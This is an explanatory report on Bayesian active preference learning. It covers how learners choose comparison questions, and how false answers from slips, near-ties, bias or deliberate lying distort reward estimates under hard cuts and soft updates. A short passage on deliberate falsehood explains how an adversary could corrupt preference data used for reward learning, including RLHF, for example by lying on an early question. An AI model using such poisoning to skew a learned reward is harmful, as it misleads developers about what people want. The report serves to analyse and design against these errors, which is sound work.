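# False answers in Bayesian active preference learning, and how to design against them

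## How a machine learns preferences by choosing its questions

Active preference learning is a family of machine learning methods in which a program infers what a person wants by asking them to choose between pairs of options, selecting each new pair based on the answers so far. The options can be two routes for a car, two motions of a robot arm or two replies from a chatbot. From the answers, the program estimates a reward function (economists and marketing researchers call it a utility function), a rule that gives higher scores to the outcomes or behaviours the person likes better. The program then looks for behaviour that scores well, so errors in the estimate lead to errors in the machine's behaviour.

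Roboticists developed much of the current method. *Learning Preferences* (2022), a thesis on robot learning, applies it to driving simulations, home robots and lower-body exoskeletons. *Active Embedding Search via Noisy Paired Comparisons*, by Canal, Massimino and colleagues, lists psychometrics, advertising and recommender systems among other sources of this kind of data. Choosing questions well matters in these settings because users may not want to answer many (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017). Language models are the best-known case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward function to people's choices between replies and then train the model to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that collecting this data often involves actively choosing the questions, though plain RLHF does not require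 it. According to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), the same model of choice has also worked with answers from AI systems that process images and text.

### Why comparisons

The main reason to learn from comparisons is that the alternatives are weak. One could write the reward function by hand, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is unclear how to do this for a robot that scrambles an egg, since the function has to take sensor readings as its input. A simple stand-in often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying the person. One could instead demonstrate the task, but robot arms with many joints are hard to steer, and people do not always want a machine to act as they do. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*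 (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Numerical ratings are also a poor option, because people do not assign them reliably. It is easier to say which of two things is better. Liu and colleagues find the same for text, where comparing two replies is much easier than writing the ideal one.

Each comparison carries very little information, at most one bit. For a set of simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained each system on 700 human comparisons. Their contractors typically took three to five seconds per question, and the experiments with people required between half an hour and five hours of human time. That is manageable for a laboratory but a lot to ask of somebody who has just bought a household robot. Active learning aims to reduce the number of comparisons needed by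 having the program choose each question based on earlier answers.

### Weights, features and half-spaces

A preference query is a question asking a person which of two options they prefer. The hypothesis space is the set of reward functions that the learner still considers possible. To make that set manageable, much of the literature assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write it as

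R(A) = w · φ(A)

where φ(A) is a list of measurements of option A and w is a list of unknown weights, one for each measurement. For a car trip the features might be average speed and distance from the nearest car. Learning the reward function then means learning w.

Under this model, the person prefers A to B exactly when w · ψ > 0, where ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) is the difference in features. If A is faster by 2 units and leaves 1 unit less room, then ψ = (2, −1), and a preference for A means that 2w₁ − w₂ is positive, so the weight on speed is more than half the weight on room. If all possible weights are plotted as points on a plane, the line 2w₁ = w₂ divides them into two halves. The question determines this line, and the answer determines which half is consistent with what the person said. With more features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and each half is called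 a half-space.

However many comparisons the learner collects, they cannot reveal the scale of the scores or their zero point. Doubling every weight changes no choice, which is why Bıyık and Sadigh restrict w to length 1 or less, and adding a constant to every score changes no choice either. The linear form is a strong assumption. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues taught a robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the player. A linear reward might need a separate feature for the distance to every target, whereas a more flexible function could use just the speed and angle of the shot. With a flexible function, such as a neural network, the boundary between the two sides can curve, but an answer still marks one side of it. Liu and colleagues describe even reward models for text as a weighted sum of features that the language model computes, 4,096 of them for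 the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

### One unknown weight

A single weight is enough to show the mechanics. Let a passenger's reward for a trip be

w × speed + (1 − w) × room

with w an unknown number between 0 and 1. Offer two trips, where A is faster by 1 − t and B leaves more room by t. The difference in reward is w(1 − t) − (1 − w)t, which simplifies to w − t. The passenger therefore prefers A exactly when w is above t, and by adjusting the two trips the learner can ask whether w lies above any threshold between 0 and 1.

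Suppose the true weight is 0.7 and every answer is true. The first question uses the midpoint, 0.5. The answer is yes, leaving 0.5–1. The next midpoint is 0.75, and the answer is no, leaving 0.5–0.75. At 0.625 the answer is yes again, leaving 0.625–0.75. Every answer halves the range, so after ten questions it is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024, wide and runs from about 0.6992 to 0.7002. After twenty questions, its width would be less than one millionth.

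Ten thresholds drawn at random would leave a range of about 0.18 on average, more than 180 times as wide. Random questions can still be useful. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that random half-spaces reduce a finite set of false hypotheses exponentially, in expectation. But late in the search, a question is informative only if its threshold falls in the small gap between the true weight and its closest alternatives, and a random threshold seldom does.

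### Hard cuts and soft updates

The procedure above permanently deletes every hypothesis that disagrees with an answer. Nowak (2009) analyses the same idea for any finite collection of hypotheses in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*. At each step, the algorithm asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, then discards those that the answer contradicts. Identifying one of N hypotheses takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no answers, and Nowak derives geometric conditions under which the algorithm needs at most a constant multiple of that number.

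A soft update keeps every hypothesis and changes how much each one counts. It follows Bayes' rule,

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w)

where p(w), the prior, is the probability of each weight before the answer arrives. P(answer | w), the likelihood, is the probability that a person with weight w would give that answer. Their product, rescaled to sum to 1, is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next question. Whatever the learner assumes about false answers sits inside the likelihood. That part of it is the error model, an assumption about how often, and on which questions, people answer falsely.

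The simplest error model gives every answer the same chance ε of being false. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) describes the resulting procedure for a single unknown number between 0 and 1. The learner asks whether the number is above the median of its current distribution. After a yes, it multiplies the density above that point by 2(1 − ε) and the density below it by 2ε. After a no, it does the reverse. If all values start equally likely and ε = 0.1, a yes at 0.5 leaves 90% of the probability above 0.5 and 10% below. The learner then asks about the new median, about 0.722, whereas it would have asked about 0.75 if it had ruled out everything below 0.5.

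If ε is 0, the multipliers become 2 and 0, everything below the threshold is ruled out, the new median is 0.75, and the procedure is ordinary bisection. The hard cut is therefore Bayes' rule with an assumed error rate of zero. Because later multiplications can't raise a probability of zero, one false answer can permanently rule out the true weight.

A constant error rate ignores the fact that people find some choices harder than others. The most common likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap in reward:

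P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

The number β sets how closely choices follow reward. With β = 1, a person is equally likely to pick either option when the reward gap is 0, and picks the better one 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that tests preference learning on simulated people, notes that choices are coin flips at β = 0 and become perfectly rational as β grows without limit. In that rational limit, each answer again rules out every weight on one side of the boundary. At values of β in between, an answer raises the probability of weights far inside the half-space that agrees with it, greatly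 lowers the probability of those far inside the other half, and barely changes the probability of those near the boundary.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a false answer approaches zero as the gap in value between the options widens, which is optimistic. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the probability of a false answer at 5% or more even when the right choice is obvious.

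### Three rules for choosing the next question

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so most methods work greedily. They score each candidate question by how its answer would change the current distribution, ask the highest-scoring one, update the distribution, and repeat.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, scored questions by the volume they remove from the hypothesis space, and tested the rule in simulated driving and with real users. In the version that Bıyık and Sadigh give, the learner picks the pair that maximises

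min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

where P(A | w) is the probability that a person with weights w chooses A, and E averages over the current distribution of w. Each term is the share of probability that one of the two answers would strip away before rescaling. Taking the smaller term protects against the less informative answer. Under hard cuts, a question that splits the hypotheses 90 to 10 guarantees the removal of only 10%, while an even split guarantees half. Bıyık and Sadigh estimated the averages from 1,000 sampled weight vectors, and generated questions ten at a time so that people would not have to wait for a fresh computation after every answer.

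If a question's two options are identical, every hypothesis gives each answer a probability of one half, so both terms of this formula equal one half. No question can score higher, because the terms always sum to 1. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that such an uninformative question is a global optimum of volume removal. They argue that the method had worked in practice only because the optimisation tended to settle on local optima that happened to be useful questions.

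Information gain avoids the problem. It measures the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearranged it into a form that is easy to compute:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, which comes from noise in the person's choice. Identical options score 1 − 1 = 0. A question scores the full 1 bit if it divides the hypotheses evenly and the weights fully determine the answer. If the person errs 10% of the time, the second term rises to 0.47 and the gain falls to 0.53. As a side effect, the rule favours questions that people find easier to answer.

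Both rules need samples from the distribution over weights, which are expensive to draw when the reward function is a large neural network. Christiano and colleagues instead trained an ensemble, several reward models fitted to different random resamplings of the same answers, and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. If model k gives option A a probability pₖ and the average over K models is p̄, the score is the variance

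(1/K) Σ (pₖ − p̄)²

If five models are each certain but split three to two, they score 0.24, and if all five agree, they score 0. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use disagreement as a filter. They accept a pair only if at least two of the remaining reward functions rank it in opposite ways, so that either answer rules out at least one of them.

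*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reports that disagreement is still the most common rule for choosing questions with neural networks, and that information gain is the strongest rule for small models. Its method applies information gain to neural networks by tracking uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's parameters.

In the example with one weight and a constant error rate below one half, all three rules choose the same question because their scores peak at the median. They choose different questions when the chance of a false answer varies from question to question.

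### False answers and where they come from

Xie and colleagues define a false preference as an answer that reverses the ranking given by the person's own reward function. If the passenger's weights favour trip A and the passenger says B, the answer is false. This report also calls an answer false if it contradicts the reward function the system is meant to learn, which is useful when the system has to serve somebody other than the person answering. For example, a paid rater who prefers replies that praise a friend's product may report that preference honestly and still give a false answer in this wider sense.

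False answers have at least four sources. Slips and near-ties between options mostly produce random errors, which are independent of one another. Bias and deliberate falsehood produce systematic errors, which go in the same direction across questions.

A slip is a false answer caused by pressing the wrong key or by a lapse of attention. Lee and colleagues simulate slips by flipping each answer with probability 0.1, regardless of the two options.

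Whether a question is a near-tie depends on the options it offers. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues imagine a household robot that knows only that its owner's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. Good questioning tends to produce more near-ties as it goes on. In the one-weight example, the distance between the true weight and the threshold is 0.2 at the first question and about 0.0002 at the tenth. A passenger who follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10 would answer the first correctly 88% of the time and the tenth about 50% of the time. Frazier and colleagues see the same difficulty in probabilistic bisection, where the assumption of a constant error rate becomes implausible once the search gets close to its target.

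Systematic bias can come from a misunderstanding of the task, from self-interest or from a habit of judgement. One of the simulated raters in *B-Pref* is short-sighted and gives each step of a video clip 10% less weight than the step after it, so something that happened ten steps before the end counts for about 35% of what it should. This rater makes no random errors. If it is shown a robot that stumbles early and finishes well, it will overrate the robot, and will do so again if the learner repeats the question. A learner that assumes raters weigh the whole clip evenly, with some random noise, therefore has a misspecified model, meaning that there may be no reward function in its hypothesis space that, combined with its error model, describes how the answers arise.

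Deliberate lying differs from bias because the person can choose when to do it. Xie and colleagues list intentional attacks and malicious interference among the causes of false preferences. Someone who wants to mislead the learner can answer nine questions truthfully and lie on the tenth, or lie on the first, when one answer can rule out half of the hypothesis space.

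## How a false answer misleads the learner

### One false answer under hard cuts

Suppose the passenger in the one-weight example has a true weight of 0.6, and the learner bisects with hard cuts as before. The first question is whether the weight is above 0.5. The true answer is yes, but the passenger presses the key for no by mistake, so the learner deletes everything above 0.5, including the true weight. The passenger answers every later question truthfully. The true weight is above 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, so the answer is yes each time and the estimate rises. It approaches 0.5 but can't pass it, because the learner has deleted all the higher weights.

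The error is 0.1, the distance between the true weight and the false cut, and no number of truthful answers will reduce it. A learner that estimates the weight at 0.5 will mispredict the passenger's choice whenever the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which is one question in ten if thresholds are random. The same false answer would leave an error of only 0.001 if the true weight were 0.501, but 0.45 if it were 0.95. A false answer therefore does little harm when the options are nearly tied, and more harm the further they are from a tie.

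Early false answers can cause the largest errors. If all earlier answers were true, the kth threshold in bisection lies within 1/2ᵏ of the true weight. A false first answer can put the estimated weight off by up to 0.5, a false fifth answer by about 0.03 and a false tenth answer by about 0.001.

With several features, the false cut is a plane, and every surviving set of weights lies on it or beyond it. If w stands for the true weights, the lasting error is at least

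|w · ψ| / ‖ψ‖

where ‖ψ‖ is the length of ψ. The numerator is the gap in reward between the two options, so the rule about near-ties and gross errors carries over.

Hard cuts are therefore more vulnerable to some kinds of error than to others. On a question with a reward gap of 0.4, a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10 answers falsely 1.8% of the time, for an expected loss of about 0.007. For someone who presses the wrong key on 10% of all questions, the expected loss is 0.04, more than five times as much.

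The learner gets almost no warning, because bisection asks only about thresholds inside the remaining range, where any answer fits some surviving weight. The only sign of the mistake is an unbroken run of yeses. After nine of them, a truthful passenger's weight would have to lie in the top 1/512 of the lower half, but bisection does not check for such coincidences. If the learner repeated its first question and now received the true answer, no weight would fit both answers. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) makes the related criticism that methods that progressively shrink the set of possible weights give people no opportunity to revise an opinion. Xie and colleagues prove that cutting in batches loses the true reward function in the same way.

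Even an honest answer can do this damage if the learner assumes the wrong kind of reward function. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives examples in which a person chooses between gambles. The person follows cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, but the learner assumes a simpler theory such as expected utility. The learner then turns the person's choice into an inequality that the true utility function violates, and so excludes that function.

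### Error propagation in marketing questionnaires

Marketing researchers encountered this problem early. In choice-based conjoint analysis, people choose between product descriptions, and the analyst infers a weight, called a partworth, for each level of each feature. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) proposed choosing the questions separately for each respondent. Their method keeps track of the polyhedron (a many-sided region) of partworths that fit every answer so far. It finds the region's longest axis and picks products so that the choice between them divides the region across that axis into roughly equal parts.

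They tested the method on 1,000 simulated respondents per condition, each of whom answered 16 questions that showed four products at a time. The respondents were either accurate or noisy. If two products differed only in that one had the best level of a feature and the other had the worst, an average respondent would choose correctly about 99.8% of the time in the accurate setting and about 73% in the noisy one. The table gives the error in the partworths estimated with hierarchical Bayes, a standard method that allows for false answers and draws on other respondents' data.

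| Choice of questions | Accurate, varied tastes | Accurate, similar tastes | Noisy, varied tastes | Noisy, similar tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.595 | 0.446 | 0.892 | 1.027 |
| Fixed orthogonal design | 0.815 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.964 |
| Customised to the population | 0.611 | 0.769 | 0.883 | 1.018 |
| Polyhedral | 0.570 | 0.418 | 0.928 | 1.033 |

Polyhedral questions performed best in both accurate conditions and worst in both noisy ones, though in the final column they were barely behind random questions. Every row used the same estimator, so the differences come from the questions. Toubia and colleagues concluded that it may be best not to adapt the questions when people make many errors. With their other estimator, which takes the centre of the remaining polyhedron, polyhedral questions were still best for noisy respondents with varied tastes.

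In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, published three years later, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) attributed the poor results to error propagation, in which a false answer distorts later questions and estimates. They drew a version of the passenger's problem with several features, in which the estimate is on the wrong side of a cut and can get no closer to the truth than the border. They also warned that the method is most sensitive to errors in the early choices.

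They called error propagation the likely cause but did not isolate it experimentally. Their simulations suggest that adaptive questions lose their advantage only when the noise is considerable. With eight questions and milder noise, equivalent to about 88% correct on the two-product choice above, the original polyhedral questions beat random ones under hierarchical Bayes for both varied and similar tastes, and lost to the fixed design only when tastes were similar. The 2007 paper repaired the method by replacing the single polyhedron with a weighted mixture. *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, a later alternative, also starts from the observation that the original deteriorates at high error rates.

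### Soft updates recover, at a price

With a soft update, the learner can recover from a false answer. If it assumes that each answer is correct with probability 0.9, the same false first answer from the passenger lowers the probability of the upper half of the range, which contains the true weight of 0.6, to 0.10 instead of zero. As long as the learner's next median is below 0.5, each truthful yes multiplies the probability of the upper half by 1.8.

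| Question | Threshold, hard cuts | Range left | Threshold, soft updates | Probability above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (false answer) | 0.5 | 0–0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.278 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375–0.5 | 0.401 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.4375–0.5 | 0.470 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.469 | 0.469–0.5 | 0.571 | 0.92 |

By the fifth question, the soft learner is again asking about the right half of the range, while the hard learner is still converging on 0.5.

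The learner must use further questions to recover from a false answer. A true answer to a median question multiplies the probability density at the true weight by 1.8, and a false answer multiplies it by 0.2, so offsetting one false answer takes about 2.7 true ones. After one false and three true answers, the density is about 1.17 times its starting value, whereas four true answers would have raised it to about 10.5 times that value. If more than about 27% of the answers are false, the true weight ends up with less density than it started with.

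Proofs that soft updates find the right answer depend on conditions on the error rate. The standard form of probabilistic bisection assumes the rate is known in advance and below one half, according to *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments* (2017). Frazier and colleagues drop the assumption of a known, constant rate, but their proof requires each answer to be more accurate than the update assumes, which they ensure by repeating every question until a statistical test settles it. In Nowak's version, the assumed error rate must be at least as high as the real one, so that the update isn't too aggressive. A modest number of errors can make larger reward models much worse. Xie and colleagues cite a benchmark in which PEBBLE, a method for learning neural-network rewards, did 20% worse when 10% of the preferences were false.

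### When false answers lean the same way

Soft updates shift the odds towards the true weight and away from a rival only if true answers outnumber false ones on questions whose threshold lies between the two weights. Both weights predict the same answer to every other question, so those answers leave the odds unchanged. With an assumed error rate of 10%, each true answer to a question that separates the weights multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each false answer divides them by 9. Ten answers with four false therefore multiply the odds by 81, while ten with six false divide them by 81. If six in ten answers continue to be false, more data makes the learner surer of the wrong weight, and after twenty answers the odds have been divided by 6,561.

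Assuming a higher error rate only slows this down. At an assumed rate of 40%, each answer changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. Six false answers out of ten then shift the odds against the truth by a factor of only 2.25, but sixty out of a hundred shift them by a factor of more than 3,000.

Random slips seldom make most answers false on the questions that distinguish the true weight from a wrong one, but systematic errors can, even when they are rare overall. Suppose the passenger, whose weight is still 0.6, likes to seem in a hurry and answers as if it were 0.7. The answers are false only for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7. With random thresholds, that is 10% of questions, which matches the error rate the learner assumes, but only those questions can distinguish 0.6 from 0.7. After 100 random questions, about ten will have fallen in that range, and the odds will have shifted toward 0.7 and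 away from 0.6 by a factor of about 9¹⁰, or 3.5 billion.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, established the general result. When no hypothesis describes the data correctly, the posterior still narrows, under certain conditions, to a limited set of hypotheses. These are the ones closest to the data in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a question with a few possible answers is

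D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log[P(y) / Q(y)]

where P(y) is the real frequency of answer y and Q(y) is the frequency that the hypothesis predicts. The divergence is zero if they match and grows as the hypothesis gives low probability to answers that occur often. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for models too flexible to describe with a fixed number of parameters.

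*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains the role of the divergence with a case of two hypotheses. Each answer multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that answer. Over many answers, the average logarithm of this ratio approaches the difference between the two divergences, so after t answers the odds change by a factor of about exp(t × difference). In the example with six false answers out of ten, the true weight predicts 90% yes and the rival predicts 10%, while the passenger says yes 40% of the time. The divergences, using natural logarithms, are 0.75 for the truth and 0.31 for the rival. The difference is 0.44, so ten answers shift the odds toward the rival by a factor of exp(10 × 0.44), or about 81.

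Neither hypothesis fits those answers well. The posterior only compares how well they fit, so it can approach certainty about a weight that predicts the answers poorly. Berk showed that several hypotheses can tie for the closest fit, and that the posterior may then never converge to a fixed distribution over them.

### How wrong beliefs lead to poor questions

Berk's theorem applies to data that arrive regardless of what the learner believes, a condition that *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) makes explicit. In active learning the beliefs determine the questions. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extended the theorem to a learner that repeatedly chooses an action based on its beliefs, observes the consequence and updates. They proved that its beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with nearly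 the lowest average divergence, where the average weights each action by how often the learner has taken it. (The proof requires that every observation be possible under the model, which rules out hard cuts.)

A preference learner acts by choosing questions. The hypothesis that fits best therefore depends on which questions it has asked, and its current beliefs determine which it asks next. A false answer can lead it to ask about a part of the range where it will receive further false answers.

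The passenger example can show this too. Suppose a fault in the display makes the faster trip look dangerous whenever the threshold is between 0.45 and 0.51. The passenger, whose true weight is 0.6, wrongly says no to those questions and answers all others truthfully. With a constant assumed error rate, the closest hypothesis is the one that contradicts the fewest answers. If thresholds are random, the true weight contradicts 6% of the answers. The best rival, 0.45, contradicts the truthful yeses between 0.51 and 0.6, which are 9% of the answers, so random questions lead the learner to the truth in the long run.

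Asking about the median each time leads the learner to 0.45. The first question, at 0.5, falls in the faulty range and gets a false no. The next two, at 0.278 and 0.401, get true answers, and the fourth, at 0.470, gets another false no. The remaining six questions all fall between 0.43 and 0.46, and two of them get false answers. In total, four of the ten answers are false, although only 6% of the questions the learner could have asked would produce a false answer. The learner then places 72% of its probability between 0.449 and 0.451. None of its questions fell between 0.51 and 0.6, the only range where the answers would favour 0.6 over 0.45. If the faulty range had ended at 0.49, the first answer would have been true and the same procedure would have converged on 0.6.

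Economists call a resting point of this kind a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The learner's action is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best explanation of the data that the action produces. Esponda and colleagues show that if the frequencies of a learner's actions converge, they converge to an equilibrium. However, they may never converge, and there may be more than one equilibrium. Repeating the same action can leave a learner ignorant even without false data. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) considers an outcome that depends on a + bx, where the learner chooses x. A learner that always chooses the same x cannot distinguish between values of a and b that give the same sum. Similarly, a preference learner that keeps asking about one trade-off between speed and room would learn nothing about how to weigh either against comfort.

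The same loop appears in experimental design, where an algorithm chooses which measurement to take next. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) illustrate it with an algorithm that searches for two objects by choosing where to measure a signal. With clean data, its measurements clustered around the objects. When each measurement had some chance of corruption that the model did not include, the algorithm explored the wrong places and failed to locate both objects. This single example gives no failure rate. In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) describe the impact of a wrong model as double, because active learning uses the model both to choose the data and to interpret them. They also analyse the extra prediction error. According to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026),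 experiments designed under a wrong model can be ineffective or, in extreme cases, counterproductive.

Random errors can also set off the loop if their frequency varies from question to question. Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017), in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding*, warn that median questioning might fail completely when the accuracy of the answers is unknown. A simple version of the method asks too many near-tie questions close to its target and does not converge on the target even with unlimited questions. They found that adding randomness was crucial to stopping errors from spreading. In one variant, the learner draws each threshold at random from its current distribution instead of always using the median. This would help little in the case of the passenger with the faulty display, because after the ten median questions the learner assigns less than 3% probability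 to the whole range above 0.5, so it would seldom draw a threshold between 0.51 and 0.6.

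## The view that a realistic model of error is enough

Bayes' rule caused none of the failures described so far. A learner that uses hard cuts assumes an error rate of zero, and the one misled by the faulty display assumed that every question had the same error rate. A Bayesian can argue that both learners had the wrong likelihood and that the remedy is a better likelihood.

Suppose the error model had included the fault and predicted a no between 0.45 and 0.51 whatever the passenger's weight. A no in that range would then multiply the probability of every weight by the same number, so the probabilities would be unchanged after rescaling. Questions there would give no information, and a learner that chose questions by information gain would ask elsewhere. Since the passenger answers all other questions truthfully, the learner's estimate would converge on 0.6.

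A general result supports this reply. If the true weight comes from the prior and the answers follow the likelihood, then on average another answer never lowers the probability of the true weight, whichever question the learner asks. Take two equally likely weights and a question that separates them, with an error rate of 10%. The probability of the true weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after a true answer and falls to 0.1 after a false one, for an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. On this view, the learner needs a likelihood that matches how people answer, and no special protection against false answers. The practical difficulty is finding such a likelihood that also lets a computer update the probabilities between questions.

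### Keeping every subset of answers in play

In their 2007 repair of the polyhedral method, Toubia and colleagues assume that a person who sees J products picks the best one with probability α′, and each of the others with probability (1 − α′)/(J − 1). An equivalent description is easier to work with. The person answers properly with probability α and otherwise picks at random. A random pick lands on the best product 1/J of the time, so α′ = α + (1 − α)/J, which rearranges to

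α = (Jα′ − 1) / (J − 1)

With two products and α′ = 0.9, α is 0.8. The person answers properly 80% of the time and tosses a coin 20% of the time, and half of the coin tosses come out right.

A proper answer cuts the polyhedron as before, and a random one carries no information. The learner does not know which answers are which, so it considers every possibility. For each subset s of the q answers so far, let Φₛ be the polyhedron of partworths that fit all the answers in s, ignoring the rest. The posterior is a mixture of uniform distributions over these polyhedra,

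p(w | answers) = Σₛ ωₛ × Uniform(Φₛ), with ωₛ ∝ α^|s| × (1 − α)^(q − |s|)

where |s| is the number of answers in the subset and ωₛ is its share of the mixture. If no partworths fit a subset, it drops out and the other shares grow to fill the gap. The formula for ωₛ is an approximation. The exact share has a further factor, J^|s| times the fraction of the original region that Φₛ fills, and this factor equals 1 when the answers in s have cut the region into J equal parts each time.

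In one example, the true weight is 0.6, α is 0.8, and the passenger falsely says no when asked about 0.5. The posterior is then a mixture, 80% uniform over 0–0.5 and 20% uniform over 0–1. The centres of these two parts are 0.25 and 0.5, so the centre of the mixture is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The learner asks about 0.3 next, and the passenger truthfully says yes.

| Answers treated as proper | Range that fits them | Share of mixture | Exact share |
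|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.3–0.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Only the no at 0.5 (false) | 0–0.5 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Only the yes at 0.3 (true) | 0.3–1 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0–1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The last two rows still include the true weight. The probability of the range above 0.5 was 0.10 after the false answer and is now 0.13, or 0.19 with the exact shares, so the approximation slows the recovery a little. If the learner had instead repeated the question at 0.5 and received the true answer, the first row would drop out, the two middle rows would balance, and the probability above 0.5 would return to one half. Hard cuts are the special case where α′ = 1 and the whole mixture goes to the subset that contains every answer.

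To choose the next question, the method averages the centres of the polyhedra and finds the direction that best summarises their longest axes, weighting each polyhedron by its share in both steps. The number of subsets doubles with every answer and reaches 65,536 after sixteen. When there are too many, the program works through them from the largest share down until it reaches a time limit, which Toubia and colleagues set at one second with real respondents and ten seconds in simulations. If α is above one half, the subsets that ignore the fewest answers have the largest shares, so a short time limit discards the explanations in which many answers are false. The learner would need those explanations if many answers really were false.

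### Simulated shoppers and real wine drinkers

Toubia and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated respondents per condition. Each respondent answered eight questions, with four products per question. The respondents followed an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to four options, so the assumption of a constant α′ was only roughly right. The table gives the error in the partworths under hierarchical Bayes.

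| Choice of questions | Accurate, varied tastes | Accurate, similar tastes | Noisy, varied tastes | Noisy, similar tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed orthogonal design | 0.562 | 0.450 | 0.644 | 0.604 |
| Customised to the population | 0.514 | 0.404 | 0.610 | 0.597 |
| Polyhedral | 0.497 | 0.441 | 0.599 | 0.630 |
| Polyhedral with error model | 0.487 | 0.438 | 0.586 | 0.612 |
| Polyhedral with error model and prior | 0.448 | 0.392 | 0.584 | 0.595 |

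The error model improved the polyhedral questions in every column, but by 3% at most. Across four ways of estimating the partworths, the modified questions never did worse than the originals and did significantly better in 9 of 16 comparisons. For accurate respondents, most of the gain came from the prior, which gave the learner a rough idea of the population's tastes. The original questions had been weakest for noisy respondents with similar tastes, and with the error model alone they still did worse than both non-adaptive designs for this group.

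Modelling response error helped more in estimating preferences than in choosing questions. When Toubia and colleagues kept the original polyhedral questions but replaced the centre of the single polyhedron with the centre of the mixture, the estimation error fell by 10% to 19%. This favours the Bayesian view, because it means much of the damage came from taking the answers too literally.

The evidence from real people is weaker. Toubia and colleagues recruited 2,255 wine enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand for a study of screw caps. Each person completed two ten-question questionnaires, each from a different method, and later ranked six cases of wine. In most countries, the ranking gave them a 1 in 200 chance of winning a case. The researchers measured how well the estimated partworths predicted the ranking.

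The larger comparison, with 1,728 people, tested polyhedral questions with an error model against questions customised to the population. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.483 for the polyhedral questions and 0.449 for the customised ones in Australia and New Zealand, and 0.300 and 0.293 in the United States. The overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06). Among the other 527 people, the original polyhedral questions, which have no error model, also did better than a fixed design (0.468 against 0.430).

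These results support adaptive questions more than they support the error model. The planned experiment did not compare the two polyhedral methods directly. A programming error gave 204 Australians one questionnaire of each kind, and the version with the error model did better, but the sample was too small for the difference to be significant. Adding the error model to the estimates raised the average correlation from 0.350 to 0.366, which could easily be chance (p = 0.30). Hierarchical Bayes, which allows for errors in its own way and pools information across people, reached 0.411.

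### Regularised and ellipsoidal questionnaires

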